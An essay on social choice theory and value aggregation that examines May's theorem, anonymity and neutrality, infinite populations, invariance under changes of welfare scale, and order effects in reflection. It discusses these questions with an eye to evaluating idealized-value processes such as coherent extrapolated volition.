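Suppose there are two options, *x* and *y*. Let *D*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if voter *i* prefers *x*, −1 if the voter prefers *y*, and 0 if indifferent. A rule *f* turns the votes into a group verdict of 1, −1 or 0. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. In *Kenneth O. May* (2009), Hansen lists the conditions and gives, for each, a rule that violates it but meets the other three.

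| Condition | What it requires | What it assumes | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every set of votes gives exactly one verdict: 1, 0 or −1 | The votes settle the matter, if only as a tie | Majority rule that adopts both options in a tie |
| Anonymity | Exchanging votes between voters never changes *f* | Nothing about a voter matters except the vote | One person's vote counts twice |
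| Neutrality | Reversing every vote reverses the verdict | Neither option has a prior claim | *x* needs a two-thirds majority |
| Positive responsiveness | If the verdict is a tie or *x*, and one voter moves towards *x*, the verdict is *x* | One person's support is enough to break any tie | An option wins only if everyone prefers it |

The proof starts with anonymity, which makes the verdict depend only on how many people vote each way. If *x* and *y* have equal numbers of votes, reversing every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so the verdict must stay the same. But neutrality requires the verdict to change sign. Only 0 equals its own negative, so the verdict is a tie. Responsiveness then ensures that one more supporter makes *x* win and that further supporters keep it winning. The same reasoning applies to *y*.

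These conditions are less innocent than a complete relabeling. May's anonymity exchanges people's votes and leaves the rest of their lives in place, so it is a partial permutation. Imagine a vote on flooding a valley to make a reservoir. If a farmer who lives in the valley trades votes with someone who lives on a hill, the result must not change. Anyone who thinks that people with more at stake should have more say will reject this. Neutrality has a similar problem with a constitution that makes change harder than staying put, because it swaps the votes for the two options without swapping which one is the status quo. (Anonymity also covers only those who have a vote, and who should have one is a separate matter.)

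*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers et al., 2021) gives an example in which nobody has more at stake. Voters 1 to 3 live in one county, 4 to 6 in a second and 7 to 9 in a third. Each county chooses a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote. If voters 1 to 5 support policy A and the rest support B, A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, A still has five supporters but carries only one county, so B wins. The rule therefore violates May's anonymity condition, although no voter has a privileged position. If the voters swap counties as well as votes, the result never changes.

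A committee whose chair decides everything also passes that more lenient test, because the decision stays the same if somebody else takes over both the chair's title and the chair's vote. Equivariance under complete relabeling is easy to accept, but it excludes little. It forbids a rule that puts Professor X in charge by name, but allows one that puts the chair in charge.

Bartholdi and colleagues propose an intermediate condition, that all voters should have the same role. For any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate must put one in the other's place without ever changing a result. The counties meet this condition, but the dictatorial chair does not. Most of us would want more from a voting rule than identical roles, because Bartholdi and colleagues also show that some rules of this kind let a group of about 2√*n* out of *n* voters decide the outcome if its members occupy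 the right positions. In an electorate of 140 million, that is roughly 24,000 people.

#### Does equality require counting heads?

Responsiveness isn't a symmetry, and moral philosophers have disputed its ethical counterpart for decades. Derek Parfit thought that if you can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, you must save the two: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." John Taurek thought you may save either Al or the other two, and that a policy of always saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person.

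Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that Parfit's and Taurek's views both treat people as equals. Parfit's view resembles majority rule, while Taurek's resembles a unanimity rule, which gives everyone the same veto. Both rules are anonymous, but only majority rule is responsive. Muñoz sets aside cases in which the rescuer has special obligations, and conjectures that no theory-neutral argument will settle whether the numbers count. If that is right, an evaluator can't infer "follow the majority" from "treat people alike" without a further moral premise.

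May's result is also limited to two options. Hansen points out that with more than two, plurality voting and rank-order scoring can both satisfy versions of May's conditions, though they often produce different winners. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) uses one such version to argue for plurality rule, which democratic theorists have traditionally thought poorly of.

### Two people who want opposite things

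Even anonymity and neutrality together can be too much to require. In the example of the school that can't afford both its library and its pool, suppose that only two parents turn up.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Library over pool | Pool over library |
| After swapping the options | Pool over library | Library over pool |
| After swapping the people as well | Library over pool | Pool over library |

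The last row is the same as the first. Suppose our rule chooses the library in the original case. Neutrality requires it to choose the pool once we swap the options, and anonymity requires it to still choose the pool once we also swap the people. But the two swaps together return us to the original case, where the rule chose the library. A rule that starts by choosing the pool runs into the same contradiction, so no rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy both neutrality and anonymity. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof and describes the result as so basic that it never got a name.

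The problem can arise in larger groups too. Xia cites Hervé Moulin's theorem that, when voters rank all the options, the conflict exists exactly if the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding the divisor 1. It arises with six voters and five options, because 5 = 2 + 3, but not with seven voters and two options. Troublesome cases become rarer as the number of voters, *n*, grows, at a rate that depends on the tie-breaker. According to *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), under rules that score options by rank, the likelihood that common tie-breakers such as a fixed list of options violate one of the symmetries shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*. A better tie-breaker for four options reduces it to the order of 1/*n*⁶.

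One option is to declare a tie. That may be enough for idealized values, since a ranking of outcomes can contain ties, but the school has to close something. Feys proves that if some relabeling swaps two competitors and leaves all the information about them unchanged, nobody can rank one above the other without using something outside that information, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order. He thinks Wimbledon faced this problem in 2010, when John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut 70–68 in the final set. The tournament later capped the final set at 12–12, followed by a short playoff. Feys argues that this only moved the arbitrariness elsewhere, which is a little harsh, since the playoff is still decided by playing tennis.

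A fair coin treats Ann and Bob alike because each has a one-in-two chance, and swapping the people or the options doesn't change those odds. The result of the toss lacks this symmetry, since only one of them gets their way. The random seed in a specification works like the coin. For any single seed, *V(s)* is one winner, which breaks a symmetry, so an evaluator should run the process with many seeds and check whether the frequencies are equivariant.

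The coin's appeal also depends on the options being really tied. Taurek said that if equal concern were his only motive, he would toss a coin to choose between saving one person and saving several. Parfit would regard that as a serious mistake.

### Infinitely many people

A reflection process with a finite number of participants may still have to rank outcomes with infinitely many people, for example if the future never ends. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero. In outcome *w*, everyone numbered above 0 has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. Outcome *w*⁺ is the same except that person 0 also has a welfare of 1.

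This harms nobody and helps person 0. By the Strong Pareto principle, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better, so *w*⁺ is better than *w*. But we can also produce *w*⁺ just by rearranging *w*. Give person 0 the welfare that person 1 had, give person 1 the welfare that person 2 had, and so on in both directions:

*w*⁺(*n*) = *w*(*n* + 1)

Full anonymity makes any outcome exactly as good as any rearrangement of it, so *w*⁺ and *w* must be equally good. We therefore can't keep both principles. This conflict can't arise with finitely many people, because rearranging them doesn't change how many have a welfare of 1.

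#### Which principle should give way?

Full anonymity conflicts with even the mildest Pareto principle if welfare can take enough different values. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) considers a version of Pareto that applies only when all but finitely many generations are better off. This version doesn't apply to *w*⁺ and *w*, since only one person gained. But suppose person *n* has a welfare of *n*, and we add 1 to everybody's welfare. Everyone gains, yet the new outcome is again a rearrangement of the old one.

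We could instead weaken anonymity so that it covers only rearrangements of finitely many people. This is consistent with Strong Pareto, but Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, doubt that it captures impartiality, because it permits rankings that depend on the order in which we list people. They prefer a requirement that allows any rearrangement π, however large, as long as we apply it to both outcomes:

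*w* is at least as good as *v* if and only if *π(w)* is at least as good as *π(v)*

This is equivariance for rankings. Full anonymity compares an outcome with a rearrangement of it, which changes how well off person 0 is, since she is better off in *w*⁺ than in *w*. Rearranging both outcomes together preserves such differences. With Ann and Bob, this was enough to show that an outcome and its relabeling are equally good, because swapping two names twice restores the original outcome. Repeating the shift from *w* to *w*⁺ never restores *w*, so equivariance is consistent with each repetition raising one more person and giving a better outcome than the last.

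The drawback is that some outcomes can't be ranked, as the philosopher Amanda Askell argued in 2018. Let *v* be the outcome in which everyone numbered below 0 has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. Exchanging each person *n* with person −*n* turns *w* into *v* and *v* into *w*, so neither can be better than the other. Suppose they are equally good. Let *w*⁻ be the same as *w* except that person 1 has 0 instead of 1. Strong Pareto implies that *w* is better than *w*⁻, so *v* must be better than *w*⁻ too. But if we exchange person 2 with person −1, person 3 with person −2, and so on, *v* and *w*⁻ trade places, so *w*⁻ must also be better than *v*. This is a contradiction, so *w* and *v* are not equally good either.

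Goodman and Lederman accept this gap. Their criterion adds up everyone's gains and losses and ranks two outcomes only when the result doesn't depend on the order of addition. Between *w*⁺ and *w* the sum is 1, so *w*⁺ is better. Between *w* and *v* there are infinitely many gains of 1 and infinitely many losses of 1, and reordering them can make the running total rise or fall without limit. They prove that, for outcomes with finitely many different welfare levels, no ranking that satisfies their axioms compares more pairs than this one. One of those axioms, about mixing outcomes, excludes some egalitarian views. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a process is broken just because it doesn't rank *w* against *v*.

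Others disagree about which principle to keep. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) discusses an approach that keeps Pareto and lets infinite rearrangements change the value of an outcome. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, see a case for full anonymity in choices that affect who will be born, such as climate policy. Person 0 under one policy may have no counterpart under another, so the same number need not refer to the same person in both outcomes. If it did, person 0 could complain about getting 0 when 1 was available, but otherwise there may be no one with that complaint.

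## Is it neutral to change the scale on which welfare is measured?

When we gave Ann a welfare of 10 and Bob a welfare of 4, we assumed that their welfare can be measured on the same scale. Anyone who combines many people's preferences has to justify that assumption. Coherent extrapolated volition, for instance, gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, so whoever runs it must measure how strong each preference is.

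Suppose Ann rates her wish for the library at 8 and Bob rates his wish for the pool at 5. We can't conclude that Ann cares more until we know that they used the same unit, since 8 kilometres, for example, is slightly shorter than 5 miles. Some ways of combining welfare also need a shared zero point. A plain sum doesn't need one if the same people exist in every outcome, because adding 100 to all of Bob's numbers adds 100 to every total. But the zero point matters if a rule gives extra weight to people who are badly off, or if some outcomes contain more people than others.

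The economist Kenneth Arrow said he would like to be a utilitarian, but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" The philosopher Jacob Nebel explains the worry in *Extensive measurement in social choice*. We can add two heights, but it isn't clear what the sum of two minerals' hardness would be, and Nebel thinks it is an open question whether welfare is more like height or hardness. If it is like height, changing its unit looks as harmless as measuring height in centimeters instead of meters.

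### What the invariance requirement rules out

Economists turned that thought into a formal requirement, using a framework that Amartya Sen introduced in 1970. A welfare measure *w* gives each outcome a list of numbers, one per person. Two measures are informationally equivalent if they represent the same facts about people's welfare. Informational invariance requires a rule to rank outcomes the same way under both. If *w* and *w′* are equivalent, then:

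*w(x)* is at least as good as *w(y)* if and only if *w′(x)* is at least as good as *w′(y)*

When we can compare less about people's welfare, more measures of it are equivalent, so fewer rules give the same ranking under all of them. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) showed how much this limits the choice of rule. They considered rules that satisfy Strong Pareto and rank two outcomes using only people's welfare in those two, and varied what we can compare between people.

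| What we can compare between people | Rescaling that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's numbers go through that person's own increasing function | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses | We add a different constant to each person's numbers and multiply everyone's by the same positive number | The sum of welfare |
| Levels | Everyone's numbers go through the same increasing function | Absolute priority to the worst off, or to the best off |

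The results for gains and for levels also assume anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. The result for levels also assumes separability, which means that people whose welfare is the same either way don't affect the ranking.

When we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, only the sum matters. Suppose that in one outcome Ann has 10 and Bob has 4, and in another they both have 7. We may subtract 7 from all of Ann's numbers and 4 from all of Bob's, which turns the outcomes into (3, 0) and (0, 3). These differ only in who has the 3, so anonymity makes them equally good, and the original outcomes must be equally good too. The same steps work for any two outcomes in which Ann and Bob have the same total. Many people criticise utilitarianism for ignoring how welfare is distributed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the invariance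 axiom already has this indifference built in.

If we can compare only levels of welfare, we cannot compare the sizes of gains and losses. Suppose Ann can go from 3 to 10 if Bob drops from 2 to 1. An increasing function can turn these four numbers into any other four in the same order, so that Ann goes from 10 to 11 while Bob drops from 9 to 1. A rule that favours Ann in the first case must also favour her in the second. It has to favour either the better-off person in every such conflict or the worse-off person in every one. Favouring the worse off leads to leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person whom the choice affects.

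Utilitarianism satisfies all the conditions that single out leximin except the one about rescaling welfare. So someone who changes their mind only about which rescalings are harmless can move from maximising total welfare to giving the worst off absolute priority.

Engineers still choose welfare measures this way. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), on traffic control, derives the form of the welfare function from the comparisons that the designer accepts. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes how inefficient selfish behaviour looks if we add utilities, but not if we multiply them. That is a good reason to multiply when the players' units are unrelated, but a poor one when we know how to compare them.

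### A change of unit that reverses the ranking

Philosophers often assume that we can compare not only levels and gains of welfare but also ratios, so that it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another. Welfare then has a ratio scale, like mass, and the only harmless rescaling is to multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive number.

Consider a rule that values a life with welfare *w* at 1 − e<sup>−*w*</sup> and adds up the values. This is a prioritarian rule, meaning that a given gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. Here is how it compares two distributions between two people:

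| | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.264 | 1.258 |
| All welfare numbers divided by ten | 0.190 | 0.230 |

Dividing by ten reverses the ranking. For small numbers, 1 − e<sup>−*w*</sup> is almost equal to *w*, so the rule behaves almost like a plain sum, and (0.5, 2) has the larger sum.

If dividing by ten only makes the unit ten times as large, the rule seems defective, because nobody's life has changed. The legal scholar Matthew Adler rejects rules of this family for that reason. He asks what further information could justify ranking the outcomes differently if two measures contain the same information about levels, differences and ratios.

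But on one reading, the rule was fine and we forgot to convert a constant in it. In full, the rule values a life at 1 − e<sup>−*w*/λ</sup>, where λ is a fixed amount of welfare. We had left λ out because it was 1 in the old unit. In the new unit it is 0.1, which makes the totals 1.264 and 1.258 again.

#### Utils and shmutils

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, defends the second reading. (A "shmutil" is his name for a rival to the util, the usual imaginary unit of welfare.) He argues that economists went wrong by treating welfare levels as bare numbers. A mass is 5 kilograms, not 5, and likewise a person's welfare is 5 utils, not 5. A formula for such quantities often needs a constant with a unit of its own. If a tree doubles in height every year, its height after time *t* is:

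*h(t)* = *h(0)* × 2<sup>*t*/(1 year)</sup>

If we leave out "1 year" and measure time in months, the formula makes the tree 4,096 times as tall after one year. Nobody concludes from this that trees can't grow exponentially or that the year is the natural unit of time.

According to Nebel, the usual requirement fails to distinguish between two operations that both look like multiplying by *k*. Converting utils to shmutils changes nothing about anyone's life, whereas multiplying everyone's welfare by *k* makes them better or worse off, which may well matter in a theory of justice. Because the requirement covers both, he thinks it mistakenly excludes several moral views.

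One such view gives priority to the worse off only below some level at which people have enough. Suppose that level is 50 utils. This view prefers (45, 45) to (60, 30), because the totals are equal and the person with 30 has priority. If everyone's welfare doubles, the choice is between (90, 90) and (120, 60). Everyone now has enough in both cases, so no one has priority and the two are equally good. The ranking changes because the level stays at 50, so anyone who calls this a failure of invariance is objecting to the idea of having enough.

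Critical-level utilitarianism, a view about which lives make the world better, fails too. It subtracts a fixed level, say 5, from each person's welfare before summing. On this view, a world with one person at 10 is better than a world with that person and a second at 1. But if everyone were ten times better off, the second person would be at 10, and adding them would be an improvement.

Some egalitarians also care about absolute gaps. After the strikes of May 1968 in France, an agreement raised everyone's pay by the same percentage. In Serge-Christophe Kolm's account, labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more while executives on 800 got 100 more, and the radicals felt cheated. Someone who applies the radicals' view to welfare will deny that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number leaves inequality unchanged.

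Nebel claims only that the way units work gives us no reason to reject these views, not that any of them is right. I think he is right, in that the argument from units supports only conversion. Converting λ along with the welfare numbers is like a complete relabeling and keeps every fact in place, while multiplying the numbers alone is like a partial permutation and moves people relative to a level that matters in the theory.

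### Putting the scale into the specification

Sen himself noticed in 1977 that the invariance requirement doesn't distinguish a general rise in welfare from a switch to a smaller unit of measurement. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark 2016) shows how this leads to a contradiction. To put its example in terms of length of life as the measure of welfare, suppose we prefer the option with the larger total number of years, unless somebody would live less than 25 years, in which case we prefer the option whose shortest life is longest.

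1. Option *x* gives two people 40 and 70 years, and option *y* gives them 50 each. Everyone reaches 25, so we prefer *x*.
2. Now halve every life. Option *x* gives 20 and 35 years, and *y* gives 25 each. We prefer *y*.
3. Write the halved lives in half-years. The numbers are 40 and 70 for *x*, and 50 each for *y*.

Since we changed only the unit between steps 2 and 3, we should still prefer *y*. But the numbers in step 3 are the same as in step 1, and the standard framework requires the same numbers to produce the same ranking, so we should prefer *x*.

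Morreau and Weymark propose to fix this by giving the rule the scale as well as the numbers. "40 years" and "40 half-years" are then different inputs, and the rule is required to keep its ranking only when the numbers and the scale change together. Nebel objects that this leaves us with a separate rule for each scale when we wanted one rule for all scales. Either way, a specification has to state the unit.

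Once we do that, the requirement excludes very little. Morreau and Weymark point out that we can choose the ranking for one scale freely, subject to any other axioms we accept, and then work out the rankings for the other scales. Maurice could make any set of choices consistent by redescribing his options. Similarly, a theorist can protect any rule against a change of unit by dividing each person's welfare by a fixed amount of welfare. That amount may be hard to justify, which is an objection to the theory even though the arithmetic is sound.

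### A better defence of the usual requirement

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, constructs a defence of the usual requirement that doesn't depend on confusing a change of unit with a change in welfare. If we can judge how well off people are only by comparing them with other people and other outcomes, then doubling everyone's welfare in every possible outcome would leave all our comparisons the same, and we could never discover the doubling. Perhaps there would not even be a doubling to discover, in which case there would be no change for a ranking of outcomes to reflect.

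Nebel replies that physicists can call a doubling of all masses undetectable because they already know the laws of physics, whereas we are still arguing about the laws of ethics. If we are confident that the two cases call for different rankings, that confidence could be evidence about which case we are in. He adds that two possibilities can differ even if nobody can tell them apart. We can't distinguish the real world from a perfect illusion produced by an evil demon, but few of us conclude that they are the same.

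He concedes that a theory without special constants is simpler, and that we should prefer it if other things are equal. He also admits that some uses of constants are grotesque. Suppose welfare consists only of rankings, with no strengths of preference and no comparisons between people. We could still pick an arbitrary set of numbers for each person and add them up, which he compares to ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches.

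Nebel isn't particularly bothered that the correct ranking might be unknowable. The designer of a reflection process should be more bothered, because somebody has to choose λ before the process can run. A smaller λ gives more priority to the worse off. Our rule ranks (1, 1) above (0.5, 2) when λ is 1 util, and below it when λ is 10 utils. The totals are the same as in the table, but here the two rankings reflect a disagreement about justice, which converting units can't settle.

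### Moving the zero point

Some prioritarian rules give the same ranking when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number. Adler favours one family of such rules, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. One Atkinson rule adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so doubling everyone's welfare multiplies each total by √2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But this rule requires a meaningful zero, and it can't be applied below zero because negative numbers have no real square roots. If zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, then a life of unrelieved suffering has negative welfare.

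We could avoid negative numbers by setting zero, for each choice, at the lowest welfare that anyone would have under any available option. Nebel shows what goes wrong. Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and we can either benefit both of them by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. Then someone adds a third option, which is to make both their lives 100 units worse. Nobody wants it, but it lowers the zero point by 100:

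| | Benefit both | Benefit Bob alone | Harm both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | (1, 1), total 2.00 | (0, 3), total 1.73 | |
| Three options | (101, 101), total 20.10 | (100, 103), total 20.15 | (0, 0), total 0 |

The rule helps both people when there are two options, but only Bob when there are three. The square root curve is steep near zero and almost straight around 100, so lowering the zero point removes nearly all the priority for Ann. Anyone who preferred to help Bob could get their way by proposing a gratuitous harm and then not choosing it. It is hard to believe that this new option should affect which of the old ones we choose, even if, as some people think, a new option can legitimately do so.

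The difficulty isn't special to square roots. Nebel proves that if welfare can be positive or negative, no continuous prioritarian rule survives multiplication. (A continuous rule is one in which tiny changes in welfare don't overturn a strict preference.) Take four people, all at 0:

1. For some loss *v*, giving one person 1 and another −*v* is exactly as good as leaving everyone at 0. So (1, −*v*, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) are equally good.
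2. If doubling everyone's welfare can't affect the ranking, (2, −2*v*, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) are equally good too.
3. Transferring 1 from the first person to the third and *v* from the fourth to the second narrows the gaps between them. A prioritarian must say that the result, (1, −*v*, 1, −*v*), is better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
4. But by step 1, giving the first pair 1 and −*v* makes things neither better nor worse. By anonymity and separability, doing the same to the second pair makes no difference either. So (1, −*v*, 1, −*v*) and (0, 0, 0, 0) are equally good, which contradicts step 3.

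The exponential rule avoids this contradiction because multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number can change its ranking unless we also convert λ. Moving the zero point doesn't change its ranking when the population is fixed, since adding the same amount to everyone's welfare multiplies every e<sup>−*w*/λ</sup> by the same factor. The square root rule's ranking can change when the zero point moves but not when welfare is multiplied, and the plain sum's ranking stays the same in both cases.

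In 1978 the economist Eric Maskin proved that the sum is the only continuous rule that satisfies Strong Pareto, anonymity and separability and is unaffected by changes to the unit or zero point of the welfare scale. This makes the sum look like the only rule free of arbitrary choices. But the two invariances together exclude every continuous rule that gives priority to the worse off, even though each looks as innocent as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An evaluator who wants to stay neutral between utilitarians and prioritarians should therefore require only that the ranking stay the same when the welfare numbers, the rule's constants and its zero point are all converted together.

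## Is the order of presentation irrelevant?

Suppose the parents choosing between the school's library and its pool vote on a ballot that lists the library first. Before voting, they hear the case for the library and then the case for the pool. In the year before the vote, their children spent one term using only the library and the next using only the pool, so that everyone could see what each was worth. An evaluator could reverse any of these orders, but the effects would be very different. Reordering the ballot changes where each option appears on the page, and swapping the speakers changes when people hear each argument. Swapping the terms may change the people themselves, since a child who spends the autumn learning to swim may have less patience for books in the spring.

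### Position on the page

Position is the easiest of these to judge, because a place in a list is a kind of name. If the pool moves from line two to line one and nothing else about it changes, "the option on line one" now means the pool. We can therefore ask for the same equivariance as when Ann and Bob exchanged names. A parent who wanted the pool should still want it, and under no theory of justice does being near the top of a list count in an option's favor.

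Like a name, a position can carry information. A doctor may list treatments in the order she recommends them, and a patient who picks the top one is taking her advice. An evaluator can remove this information by ordering the options at random and telling everyone so. Position can also affect what people read. If a voter stops reading after twelve of forty options, she won't see an option that has been moved from line five to line thirty. The result may then change because her information has changed. A shorter list or a more patient voter would fix this.

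### When order has to cancel out

It helps to consider the order of arguments first for a factual question, such as whether the school's pool leaks. A Bayesian reasoner starts with the odds of a leak, which are the probability that the pool leaks divided by the probability that it doesn't. For each new finding, she multiplies the odds by an evidence ratio, which is the probability of that finding if the pool leaks divided by its probability if it doesn't.

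Say the odds start out even, which makes them 1. A damp patch in the boiler room is three times as likely if there is a leak, so its ratio is 3. A normal water bill is half as likely if there is a leak, so its ratio is 1/2. The two possible orders give:

1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 0.6. The order cancels out because multiplication gives the same product either way.

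This works even if the findings are connected, provided that the reasoner allows for the connection. Suppose two neighbours report a puddle, but both are repeating what the caretaker told them. Whichever report she hears first has a ratio of 3, and the other then has a ratio of 1 because it adds nothing. In general, for a hypothesis H and findings A and B:

P(A | H) × P(B | H and A) = P(B | H) × P(A | H and B)

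Both sides equal the probability of finding A and B together if H is true. A careless reasoner who counts both reports at full strength gets odds of 9 instead of 3, but she makes the same mistake whichever report comes first.

The order of events can still be evidence. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that a smile followed by a frown is different evidence from a frown followed by a smile. A Bayesian treats these as two different findings. Her final beliefs must not depend on the order in which she learns things, which may differ from the order in which they happened.

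#### A judge who moves halfway

A judge might hold a view between 0 (completely against) and 1 (completely for), and move halfway to 1 after each argument for and halfway to 0 after each argument against. If he starts at 0.5 and hears an argument for and then one against, he goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In the reverse order, he goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. So the order of the same two arguments determines which side he ends up on.

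The last argument always determines half of this judge's final view, as much as all the earlier arguments and the judge's starting view combined. The second-to-last argument determines a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on.

If he hears the same two arguments over and over, his final view approaches 1/3 when each round ends with "against" and 2/3 when each round ends with "for". The gap between the two orders grows from 0.25 to 0.33, so we can't assume that long enough reflection will remove path dependence.

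A third judge gives equal weight to her starting view and to every argument she has heard. This makes her immune to order too:

| Judge | For, then against | Against, then for |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by 3 and by 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Moves halfway each time | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Averages everything equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Bayesian and the averager both pass the test of order but disagree with each other, and a judge who ignores every argument would also pass. The halfway rule would be reasonable for tracking a drifting boat, because old sightings matter less as the boat moves, but it is a poor way to settle a question whose answer doesn't change during the discussion.

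### Are arguments about values like evidence?

Whether the pool leaks doesn't depend on what the Bayesian concludes, but a person's idealized values may depend on the conclusions she reaches, because the process of reflection defines them.

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) discusses an analogy of David Enoch's. We keep a watch's batteries charged because we want the watch to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we would have no such reason to keep the batteries charged. Enoch used the analogy against theories that base a person's good on idealized desires. Someone could also use it to excuse order effects, by arguing that if one order leads to liberty and another to welfare, each result is correct for its own specification.

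Sobel replies that even if there is no hidden right answer, the purpose of idealization is to give people a more accurate understanding of what their options would be like. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't affect whichever flavour comes first. They can do this double-blind, without consulting the answer they want.

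The ice cream example shows how an evaluator can criticise some order effects without knowing the right answer. If participants have forgotten the case for liberty by the time they vote, the order has left them with a worse understanding of their options. Those who favour liberty and those who favour welfare can both see that as a defect.

The Bayesian model also fits arguments less well than evidence. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so she learns nothing new from an argument that only points out an implication. Reflection is for people who haven't drawn all those conclusions, and they may need to hear arguments in a particular order to draw them at all.

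Still, the Bayesian is the right model for a large class of cases.

If the participants understand each argument in either order and have all of them in mind at the end, both orders leave them with the same material. Someone who ranks liberty first only because she heard about it last can't offer that as a reason for her ranking. The requirement that order make no difference here is value-laden but neutrally defensible, like the judgment about the speaker's hair colour.

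#### Some things have to come first

A pupil who studies algebra before arithmetic understands much less of the algebra. An argument about whether future people have rights may mean little to someone who hasn't yet worked out what a right is. Reversing the order in cases like these changes what people understand, so we shouldn't expect the output of reflection to stay the same.

Anyone promoting a doctrine can claim that it should be taught in a particular order. Cult recruiters, for example, may save the strangest teachings for members who have already accepted the milder ones. To distinguish teaching from indoctrination, an evaluator can check whether people who followed the recommended order are better at explaining the later arguments, including the objections to them. A teacher who starts with arithmetic can show that her pupils do better at algebra, whereas a recruiter may be able to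 show only that more people agree with him.

### Experiences that change the judge

Philosophers have examined the order of experiences in a long debate about full-information accounts of a person's good, such as Railton's ideal advisor theory. On these accounts, being fully informed includes grasping what each of your possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable.

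A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 applies Sobel's objections to coherent extrapolated volition. Two of his four objections assume that you can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. The idealized adviser who is supposed to compare your possible lives therefore has to try them one after another, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting them.

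The order in which an adviser experiences different lives matters if the adviser remembers the earlier ones. Someone who already knows how a detective story ends can't experience it as a new reader would, and an adviser who tries gambling after forty years as a monk learns only what gambling is like for a former monk. Two advisers could live the same lives in opposite orders and disagree about which was best, even if they knew all the same facts.

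The alternative is to give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all the memories at the end. This is meant to remove the effect of order, since the adviser begins each life with no memory of the others. Sobel objected that suddenly recalling a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the adviser may no longer be able to judge it properly. The process might also drive the adviser insane. We could insist on an adviser who stays sane, but as crazy88 and the co-author note, anyone who could do so might be too unlike you to serve as a standard for your good.

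Contrast between lives is also a problem. Sobel worried that an adviser who had lived a nearly perfect life might conclude that your ordinary life wasn't worth living, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. Your life would be no worse than before, but the adviser would be comparing it with a far better one.

#### Licorice, peach and sympathy

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes. But when you choose whether to become someone who notices other people's feelings or someone who stubbornly ignores them, you are also choosing whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

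Norlin thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, but not that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to accounts that require people to know everything about their options, and might not apply to a more modest account that requires only what a person is capable of knowing. A modest account would still have to specify which experiences come first, because what people can appreciate depends partly on what they have already experienced.

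In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, the writer Gwern suggests another way out, which is to stop requiring that the adviser be infallible. Her occasional contradictions then no longer matter much. This is sensible advice for someone estimating a quantity that exists independently. It helps less when the adviser's verdict defines your good, because we then need some other standard to tell which of her verdicts was the mistake. A commenter on Gwern's outline proposes that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed versions of you recommend one and others recommend the other. An evaluator could likewise leave two outcomes unranked when different orders of experience lead to different rankings.

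The LessWrong post prefers a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. We would simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let them vote and trade. No single adviser would have to go through every life, so nobody would need amnesia. But no member would have the experience to compare every life, and somebody would have to decide which paths are represented. The post warns that if most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The parliament therefore replaces the choice of one order with a choice of how to weight many.

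An evaluator has no general reason to call the order of experiences irrelevant when those experiences change people. Someone who learns sympathy before wielding power may end up with different values from someone who wields power first, and many moral traditions would say that learning sympathy first is the right order.

### Are experts immune?

People with enough training might disregard the order of arguments even if the rest of us can't. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

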